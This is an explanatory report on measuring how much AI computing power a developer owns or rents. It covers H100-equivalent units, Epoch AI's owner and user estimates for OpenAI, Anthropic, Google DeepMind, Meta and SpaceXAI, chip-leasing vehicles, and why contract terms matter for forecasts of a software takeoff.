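# Owned and contracted compute: how much AI computing power belongs to one developer

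## What it means to say a developer has so much compute

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX use it to train new models, run their researchers' experiments and answer customers' requests. People who forecast how fast AI could improve often start from the share of the world's compute that the leading developer has. "Has" is ambiguous here because it can mean owning chips or renting them. Most of the leading developers rent many of their chips from cloud companies, some of which sell their own AI models, and a developer may lose the use of rented chips when a contract ends.

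### Chips, H100-equivalents and power

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI work. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. The parts of each multiplication can be done in any order, so a chip that does thousands of them at once is far faster than an ordinary processor.

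AI chips differ in speed, so a count of chips alone would be misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one Nvidia H100, about 2,000 trillion. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a projection of the world's AI chips through 2027, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's later B200 at about 2.5 times the H100's, so 100,000 B200s make 250,000 H100e. The unit suits training better than running a finished model, which is usually limited by how fast a chip reads its memory. By memory speed, a B200 equals only 2.2 H100s.

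Data centre announcements often give size in megawatts or gigawatts. Dean estimated the power needed for one H100e, including cooling and other overhead, at about 1,000 watts in 2024, 700 in 2026 and 550 in 2027. The figure falls because newer chips do more work per watt. At 700 watts, a one-gigawatt site holds about 1.4 million H100e. IT power is the peak electric power of the computing equipment alone, without overhead, so a site with a gigawatt of IT power holds somewhat more.

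### The company in between

Few accelerators go straight from the chip designer to the developer that uses them. Usually a cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a data centre it has built or leased, and rents them to the developer, whose engineers use them over a network. Some of these cloud companies are hyperscalers, the largest data centre owners: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some counts, Oracle. Others are neoclouds such as CoreWeave, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The firm that runs a data centre may not own the chips in it. They may belong to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to borrow money, buy an asset such as chips, and lease it out.

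Owned compute means chips that belong to the developer or its parent company. Contracted compute means someone else's chips that the developer may use under an agreement. Together they make up the developer's compute use, which is all the capacity available to it for research, training and serving customers.

### Why a takeoff forecast needs the figure

A software takeoff is a period of rapid AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. It would begin once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Better software, such as a more efficient training method, yields a more capable model from the same chips, and that model finds the next improvement sooner. But good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress speeds up only if the first effect outweighs the second. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,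 from the research group Forethought, offers this feedback loop as a reply to sceptics who point out that AI could not design and build better chips quickly enough. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes it from two other loops, one through chip technology and one through chip production.

The number of chips matters even though the progress comes from software, because testing each idea means running experiments. A company with automated researchers can add as many as it likes by running more copies of the model, but it cannot add chips that way. In Dean's projected budget for a leading developer, research experiments take 4% of compute in 2024 and 35% in the last quarter of 2027. The share that runs the AI researchers levels off at 6%, since more of them would only wait for chips. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published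 Dean's work, found the same constraint when it rebuilt its model. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), counting experiment compute as an input pushed back the expected date of superhuman coding by about a year. An August 2026 version added that software gains take effect only through a new training run, which also needs chips and time, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's scenario work, said in a podcast published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the speed of AI progress "depends heavily on how much compute there is".

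Compute may matter less than this. Eli Lifland, who builds the group's models, expects that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would move towards kinds of research that need fewer experiments. Partly for this reason, he speeds up his own takeoff forecast, but he does so by judgement because the model leaves the effect out.

Whether a developer's compute is "roughly fixed" depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Dean puts the growth of the leading developer's compute at 3.4-fold a year, or about 1.4-fold in three months and 1.8-fold in six. Over a takeoff of a few months, compute changes little compared with software. Over a year or more it changes a lot, and the middle case of the December 2025 model depends on that growth. If only research judgement improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. A takeoff that slow therefore depends on chips that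 have not yet arrived, which someone else has to buy if the developer rents its compute.

### The compute shares in AI 2027

Many readers first saw the figure for the leader's share in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario's chip numbers come from a supplement, Dean's *Compute Forecast*, and what follows is what he expected in April 2025.

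Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027. He expected the share held by each of the two or three largest AI developers to rise from 5–10% to 15–20% over that period. A leader would then go from about 500,000 H100e, the bottom of the earlier range, to between 15 and 20 million. At 20 million, its compute would have grown about 40-fold, because the world's stock would have grown tenfold and the leader's share fourfold.

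These shares count the compute a developer uses, whether it owns or rents it. Dean lists owners and end-users separately, and notes that Microsoft and Oracle rent compute to OpenAI and Amazon rents it to Anthropic. By his estimate, OpenAI was renting about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, mostly from Microsoft, or 5% of the world's compute. For 2027 he assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would be the leader. He expected the leader to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6% of the world's compute a year later, at a cost of some $90 billion. The two lists then differ as follows.

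| Developer | Share of world compute owned, end of 2027 | Share used for developing advanced AI, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as the assumed leader | about 6% | 20% |
| Google | 18% | 16% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 9% | 12% |
| Meta | 9% | 6% |

Google and Meta use less than they own because they also run search, advertising and recommendation systems. The xAI row does not add up, since Dean has the company using only its own chips, and this inconsistency shows how rough the shares are. OpenAI's row matters most because OpenAI is the assumed leader and about 70% of the compute it uses would belong to someone else. The headline share counts rented and owned chips equally. Dean expects the rented part to grow because demand from OpenAI and Anthropic would push their investors, Microsoft and Amazon, to build more. That is a reason to expect the chips to exist, but whether the developer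 would keep access to them during a takeoff depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts.

### How long a software takeoff might last

Forecasters time AI progress between different milestones. The AI Futures Project usually starts at the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and stops at superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually every cognitive task. The milestones in between are the superhuman AI researcher, which makes a company's human researchers obsolete, and the "top-expert-dominating" AI, which at least matches the best human experts at virtually everything.

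In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

Lifland's distribution is wide. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that the passage would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. On episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, released in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, he put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten. His median for reaching the top-expert stage alone was 1.25 years. His colleague Brendan Halstead worries about steps that nobody can speed up, and in the August 2026 update he set a minimum of six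 months for a quarter of his simulated takeoffs.

The latest estimates are shorter. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. For both to arrive in 2027, the step between them has to take less than a year. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's work on the subject, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if software alone can keep progress accelerating.

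Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a takeoff driven by software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

These numbers come from a small circle of people who read and borrow from one another, and the AI Futures Project says that many of its model's parameters are guesses. Still, the faster cases mostly fall between about six months and two years, and one year comes up repeatedly. An event such as a contract's expiry, its cancellation or a change of supplier therefore matters to a takeoff estimate if it can happen within that time. An agreement that binds both sides until 2032 secures the chips, at least on paper, for any takeoff of this length that starts in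 2027, but an agreement that the owner can end on 90 days' notice, as some compute contracts allow, does not. If takeoff lasted ten years, as in the tail of Lifland's estimate, nearly every present contract would run out along the way, and this test would be of little use.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects of some delays proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would set progress back by two or three days. Losing chips differs from holding back a model, but the comparison suggests that a lasting loss of research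 capacity would set a developer back far more than one late training run.

### Owner, user, and user a year from now

Attribution, the choice of which firm to count a chip for, depends on separate questions of who owns the chip, who uses it today, and who could still use it in three months or in twelve. Suppose a special-purpose vehicle buys 100,000 H100e and leases them to a neocloud, which rents them to a developer for five years. After the first six months, either side of the rental contract can leave on 90 days' notice. The vehicle owns the chips and the developer uses them. When the contract starts, the developer can count on still having the chips in three months but not in twelve, because the neocloud could give notice after six months and take them back three months later. For a TPU that Google owns and its own researchers use, the answer to each question is Google.

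How much a wrong answer would matter depends on what the rented chips are used for. In Dean's projection for the last quarter of 2027, the leader owns about 6 million H100e and uses 15 million on average, including about 5.3 million for experiments and another 0.9 million for the AI researchers. On those numbers, a leader that lost every rented chip could just about keep its research going, but it would have nothing left for training runs, generating training data or serving the customers whose payments were meant to cover the bill.

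## Counting AI chips by who owns them

AI chips are easier to trace to their buyers than to their users, because a few companies sell nearly all of them and most of those companies report their revenue every quarter. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used those reports to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. The results are in its AI Chip Owners dataset.

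### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI first estimates the total number of chips from each chip maker. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, it divides the company's chip revenue by an estimated average price. For the chips that Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design, it also relies on analysts' estimates, press reports and the companies' own statements about volumes.

The harder step is estimating who bought the chips. Nvidia rarely names its customers, but it has said several times that its four or five largest account for about half of its data centre revenue. Averaging analysts' estimates gives Microsoft about 21% of that revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google about 8% each. Epoch AI then checks these shares against what the companies spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller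 part of its investment than the year before, which seems unlikely during an AI build-out, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Epoch also allows for discounts. If the hyperscalers make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price while theirs is 90%, so each dollar buys them about 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

For xAI, the estimate comes from the capacity of its two large data centres near Memphis. CoreWeave told its investors that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Since then it has given them only the power capacity of its data centres, from which Epoch AI works out the number of chips. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied its chip count by typical rental prices and got $4.9 billion of revenue for 2025, against the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips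 as Amazon's, because few if any had gone to outside buyers by the end of 2025.

Counting chips by owner, Epoch AI calculated that five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of them in TPUs. That was a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The table lists the main owners, with the shares of CoreWeave and xAI calculated from that total.

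| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14 million | 71% |
| Google alone (included above) | about 5 million | 25% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 3% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | almost none | close to zero |

Smaller neoclouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, national computing projects and research laboratories own most of the remaining sixth.

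These numbers are uncertain. In another version of the same calculation, Epoch AI put the five hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. It has revised the underlying sales totals by more. In early 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing capacity of all TPUs by 36% after experts commented on it, and cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's own figures. The total of 20 million H100e also includes some chips that were not yet in use, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to the next company in the supply chain, often a server assembler, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later. The two main findings still hold, because the hyperscalers' lead is much larger than these errors and the near-zero figure for OpenAI and Anthropic does not depend on the totals.

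A bigger problem is that the count ends with 2025. Even Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in mid-November, gives chip totals only through 2025. Meanwhile, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled the computing capacity of its TPU shipments from one quarter of 2026 to the next. TPUs are also the chips whose owners have become hardest to identify.

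### What counts as an owner

Epoch AI aims to describe who controls the world's AI compute. It assigns chips informally, without a strict legal or financial test, and advises readers against treating the figures as a record of company assets. It does have a clear rule for rented chips, which count for the cloud company rather than the AI lab using them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) similarly lists Nvidia chips under the owner or operator and leaves out the tenants. This way each chip appears only once and the shares add up to 100%.

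Counting chips by owner works well when one company buys the chips, runs them and rents them out. It still works at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, but Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, so they count as Oracle's.

Ownership is harder to assign in joint ventures. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the newer of xAI's Memphis sites, and will own part of Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is planning. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts all of Colossus 2 for xAI. That is sensible, since xAI runs the site and uses the chips, but it differs from the rule for rented chips, which count for the cloud company that supplies them rather than the company that uses them.

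A company may also pledge chips it owns outright as collateral for a loan. These chips still count as the company's, but its lenders can claim them if it stops repaying.

Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The neoclouds own the chips, but Microsoft decides who uses them while its contracts last. Meta owns chips and also rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. The hyperscalers' 71% therefore leaves out some chips that they control through contracts with smaller companies.

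### The vehicle that owns Anthropic's TPUs

In April 2026, Anthropic seemed about to become a large owner of AI chips. Broadcom had reported $21 billion of purchase orders from Anthropic for TPUv7 chips, and its chief executive had spoken of one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt was about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's likely TPU production, and planned to revisit its practice of counting every TPU as Google's. Each TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so 600,000 of them equal about 1.4 million H100e, as much as CoreWeave and xAI together owned at the end of 2025.

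Under the financing that emerged, another company owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows money, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. A group of lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, committed $34.5 billion, which the vehicle draws in about 16 stages as the racks of chips arrive. The vehicle's owners put in about $800 million of equity, according to press reports used in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

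Google designed the chips with Broadcom. Accounts of the sale differ. Epoch AI describes Broadcom as the vendor of TPUs, while Cape Fear Advisors says the vehicle pays Google. In either case, Google no longer owns the chips.

Broadcom agreed to support most of the debt because lenders had only a short record of Anthropic's finances and because it earns money when customers install more TPUs. Its promise covers the $30 billion of senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first, but not the $4.5 billion of junior debt. The largest senior portion pays 5.75% interest and the junior debt pays 8.5%. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference, 2.75 percentage points a year, because part of that gap reflects the senior lenders' right to be repaid first. Cape Fear Advisors found a maximum exposure of $29 billion in Broadcom's June quarterly report. The exposure grows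 as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The money from a sale would go to the senior lenders first, and the junior lenders would get whatever was left. If the sale didn't cover what the senior lenders were owed, Broadcom would make up the difference, up to its limit. Broadcom would therefore have the main say over who used the chips next, even though it does not own them. If it took over the lease, it could presumably use the racks itself or find another customer for them. None of the companies' filings gives a resale value for used TPUs, so it is unclear how much a sale would bring.

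The buildings and the chips have different owners. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power for these systems. They own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a neocloud, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running it. Google backs Fluidstack's rent. At Lake Mariner, a site owned by the developer TeraWulf, Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Fluidstack's lease there runs for ten years, with options for ten more, so it will outlast Anthropic's five-year chip lease.

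If Anthropic defaulted, different companies could therefore end up controlling the chips and the buildings. Broadcom could take over the chip lease. If the loss of Anthropic's payments also stopped Fluidstack from paying its rent, Google could take over a building with those chips inside it. Anyone who wanted to use the chips there would then probably need both companies' agreement.

Broadcom also leases equipment directly to an Anthropic subsidiary, according to contracts attached to Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, in place of the quarterly rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, so Anthropic pays no cash for now. It is unclear whether any of the vehicle's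 racks fall under this lease. If Broadcom owns the leased chips, it is a substantial owner without its own entry in the AI Chip Owners dataset.

The same gigawatt of TPUs could thus be assigned to any of several owners. Its legal owner is a company that exists to hold chips and debt and will never train a model. If it were treated like Colossus 2, it would count as Anthropic's, raising Anthropic's total from almost nothing to about 1.4 million H100e. The old practice for TPUs would count it as Google's, even though Google sold it or had Broadcom sell it. Under any of these choices, Anthropic can use the chips in the same way while it pays the rent.

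The choice will matter more if such vehicles spread. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe this one as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through 2028. At the TPUv7's efficiency, 20 gigawatts of chips would equal about 28 million H100e, more than the whole world owned at the end of 2025. Plans of this size are often scaled back or delayed, and Broadcom has told investors that Anthropic's use of the TPU capacity it has ordered for later years depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success".

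### Where an ownership count helps and where it misleads

Counting chips by owner is the right way to find out who will have them after the contracts end. When a customer leaves, a cloud company still has the chips and can use them for its own AI work or rent them to someone else. If all of Anthropic's rental agreements with Google and Amazon ended tomorrow, those two companies would have more chips to spare and Anthropic would have almost none. For a takeoff that outlasts the contracts, this count is close to what a forecaster needs. For vehicles and joint ventures, knowing the owner isn't enough, because the default terms may give someone else control of the chips, as they do with Broadcom.

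Counting chips by owner is a poor guide to how much compute a developer can use today. By this count, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI labs, have almost no chips, fewer than xAI and dozens of neoclouds that have never built a leading model. The gap may not close as they grow. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Those leases include buildings and power as well as chips, but they show where its capacity will come from. A developer that leased all its compute could have access to a large part of the world's supply and still own almost none of it.

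For Google, counting chips by owner overstates its AI lab's computing power instead of understating it. Google's 5 million H100e include the chips it rents to cloud customers such as Anthropic, so its own lab uses only some of them.

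## Counting AI chips by who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. The developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI probably had the most compute, about 1.74 million H100e, although it owned almost no chips. Google DeepMind came second with 1.58 million, less than a third of the compute Google owned.

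These figures cover research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer requests). A chip counts as used if it is installed and available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle.

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from something they or others have reported, such as electric power or spending, and converts it into chips in several steps. Each step has an uncertain input, so a program picks a random value for each input from its likely range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the stated interval contains 90% of the results. Many of the input ranges are judgements, so the intervals are only as reliable as those judgements.

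### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its compute over several years as electric power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into numbers of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales at about that time. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips until the end of 2025. It rents them on long contracts, so chips from earlier years stay in its fleet.

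The chip mix has to be measured by each chip's share of power. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips in a year, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. The first would account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year with the same mix, 60 megawatts would go to the first chip and 40 to the second.

An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and of the other computing equipment around it. The later GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much work. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e with the older chip and 1,210 with the newer one. OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025 comes to roughly 890 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI also estimates the true power at 1,950 megawatts, slightly above the disclosed figure. At 890 H100e per megawatt, that gives 1.74 million H100e.

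The 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Much of the uncertainty on the low side comes from not knowing whether OpenAI's gigawatts measure only IT power or also include cooling and other overhead. If they measure only IT power, the calculation above holds. If they include overhead, less power goes to the computing equipment, because a data centre draws between 1.1 and 1.7 times its IT power in total. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that overhead is included, partly because that would leave OpenAI with a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e.

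The result also depends on the time between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its first day of use, because a longer delay means that fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were the efficient new ones. Delays of half a quarter to two quarters can put the result anywhere from about 17% below the central figure to 16% above it. The allowance for other equipment in the building has a similar effect. Rounding OpenAI's figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts matters much less.

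OpenAI's cloud bills can be used to check its chip count. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it was running at about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI converted the year-end spending rate into chips using the hourly prices cloud companies were charging, and got 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that is about $1.70 an hour for each H100e.

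The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%, which is reassuring because one method uses no prices and the other uses no power figures. The results agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000. Dean's estimate of 460,000 lies between them. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI gave its capacity for the end of each year, while converting yearly spending to a year-end rate requires further assumptions.

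Nvidia's annual report also suggests that OpenAI uses a large number of its chips. It mentions "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, as a source of meaningful revenue through Nvidia's cloud customers. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of that.

Nvidia's sales mix will be a worse guide to OpenAI's fleet in later years because OpenAI has agreed to use more chips from other companies. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported in November that TensorWave, a cloud company, would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. That is nearly a quarter of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips and a custom chip from Broadcom. Epoch AI assumes that none of these had reached significant scale in 2025.

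### Anthropic

The power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo to investors by its main rival, OpenAI. The memo estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had a motive to make its lead look large. Quartz (2026) noted that both companies were pursuing a possible stock market listing and that OpenAI's share of US companies' AI spending had fallen from 50% to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen to 40%. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The low end also mostly covers the possibility that the memo meant total facility power.

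Anthropic uses three kinds of chip, so Nvidia's sales mix does not represent its fleet. Fleets of Nvidia chips and of TPUs both provide roughly 977 H100e per megawatt. Amazon's Trainium2 provides about 754, because each chip does two-thirds of an H100's work and uses about 870 watts. Epoch AI assumes Trainium2 accounts for 52% of Anthropic's power, which makes the average 865 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that average by the median estimate of Anthropic's power, 1,377 megawatts, gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

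The 52% is based on what is known about Amazon's sites. The Indiana campus of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. These equal 470,000 H100e and need over 600 megawatts. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e is probably also for Anthropic, though the evidence is weaker. By early 2026, Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total, drawing about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts was Trainium2, Anthropic had about 58% of these chips, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer.

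Raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Total power affects the estimate much more, and nearly all the width of the interval comes from the memo.

Anthropic's reported spending points to a smaller fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If it had paid the same price per H100e and grown at a similar pace during the year, it would have had about 700,000 H100e, below the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year, in which case its yearly spending would understate its capacity in December. Its Trainium chips and TPUs may also have cost less than Nvidia's chips, and the spending and power figures may have covered different things. The Amazon sites support the higher figure, because if both belonged to Anthropic, a total of 700,000 would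 leave almost no room for the many Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rented.

The estimate for the end of 2024 also comes from spending, because nobody has published a power figure for that date. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was then spending about $3.6 billion a year at $1.95 per H100e-hour, which works out to 209,000 H100e. The estimate for a year later is 1.19 million, nearly six times as many, but it is based on power, and spending rose only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. Anthropic's compute clearly increased a lot in 2025, but the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

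### Google DeepMind and the other labs with parent companies

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's compute from the chips Google owns. Google had about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of TPUs, or 4.98 million in total. About 69% of these, or 3.42 million, were running at the end of 2025, assuming that a chip takes 1.5 to 6 months to install. DeepMind's share of the running chips was about 46%, or 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The 46% share is the largest source of uncertainty, because it is largely a guess and could be anything from 32% to 67%.

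Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips that Google rents to customers such as Anthropic and chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for businesses. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, with a range of 20% to 61%, and 57% of the other half, which runs Google's own products and research, with a range of 40% to 81%. Averaging 35% and 57% gives DeepMind about 46% of Google's AI compute.

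Business use of Gemini probably took less than half of the roughly 2 million H100e in Google Cloud. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and Anthropic used fewer than 1 million H100e for all its inference.

The accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, help to estimate how much computing power Google uses internally. In 2025 it spent $16.8 billion on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. TPUs cost Google much less than rented Nvidia chips cost OpenAI, perhaps under $1 per H100e-hour. If half of the $16.8 billion went to compute, it would have paid for over 1 million H100e for DeepMind's research alone, though Epoch AI thinks this estimate may be too high.

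SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. Serving Gemini to consumers could use up the rest of the half of that compute used internally. That would leave almost nothing for search, advertising and the company's other products, so either the 40% is too high or the two sources define the categories differently.

If DeepMind had 51% of Google's running chips instead of the guessed 46%, it would match OpenAI, and a larger share would put it ahead.

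The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs has a similar problem. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. The lab's share of the running chips was about 52%, but could have been anywhere from 33% to 81%, because Meta also uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI adds about 91,000 H100e for rented chips, with a 25% chance that none of them were running yet. The total is 996,000 H100e, with an interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

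SpaceXAI is the easiest case because its parent has published the size of its two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. They had at least 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Rented chips and smaller sites add about 61,000, and there is a one-in-three chance that part of a further group of chips at Colossus 2 was already running. The median estimate of the total is 635,000 H100e, slightly above the 615,000 in the September announcement.

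### Models that cloud companies run for their own customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's. In this partner-hosted inference, the cloud company runs the developer's model and deals with the customer. The developer may earn money from the chips used for this without being able to move them to research.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for partner-hosted inference differently. Anthropic pays for the chips, records all the sales as its own revenue and gives the cloud company a share. Until 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips and recorded only the 20% it received from Microsoft's sales of its models. Epoch AI follows the developers' accounts, so its figure for Anthropic includes partner-hosted inference and its figure for OpenAI probably leaves it out.

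The chips that serve sales through cloud companies are probably about 10% of Anthropic's fleet. Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million as their share of these sales in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this share was 20–40% of the revenue and puts the sales at roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. The chips behind these sales were a much smaller part of the fleet because most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training. If the cloud companies' share was only 20%, the sales would be $1.8 billion and the chips serving them would be a larger part of the fleet.

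The chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equalled up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that many would raise OpenAI's total from 1.74 million to about 2.2 million H100e. Removing partner-hosted inference from Anthropic's total instead would lower it from 1.19 million to about 1.07 million. Either adjustment would treat the two companies alike and make OpenAI's lead over Anthropic larger than in the published figures.

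This choice now matters more for the question of who benefits. Since an agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts, so counting those chips as OpenAI's would credit it with compute that it neither controls nor earns money from. Leaving them out is better for a takeoff estimate, and the same reasoning supports taking about a tenth off Anthropic's total.

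### One owner and one user for each chip

Counting chips by both owner and user can lead to counting a chip twice. Analysts can avoid this by giving each chip one owner and one user at any moment, and never adding the two counts together. The user is the company at the end of the chain of rental agreements. If Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and lets OpenAI use them, the neocloud is the owner, OpenAI is the user and Microsoft is neither.

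A simple example is the New Mexico site that Oracle is building for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists the site's chips as owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI. By the end of 2028 the site should hold about 5.1 million H100e, almost three times OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. All of these chips will be added to Oracle's total when chips are counted by owner, and to OpenAI's when they are counted by user.

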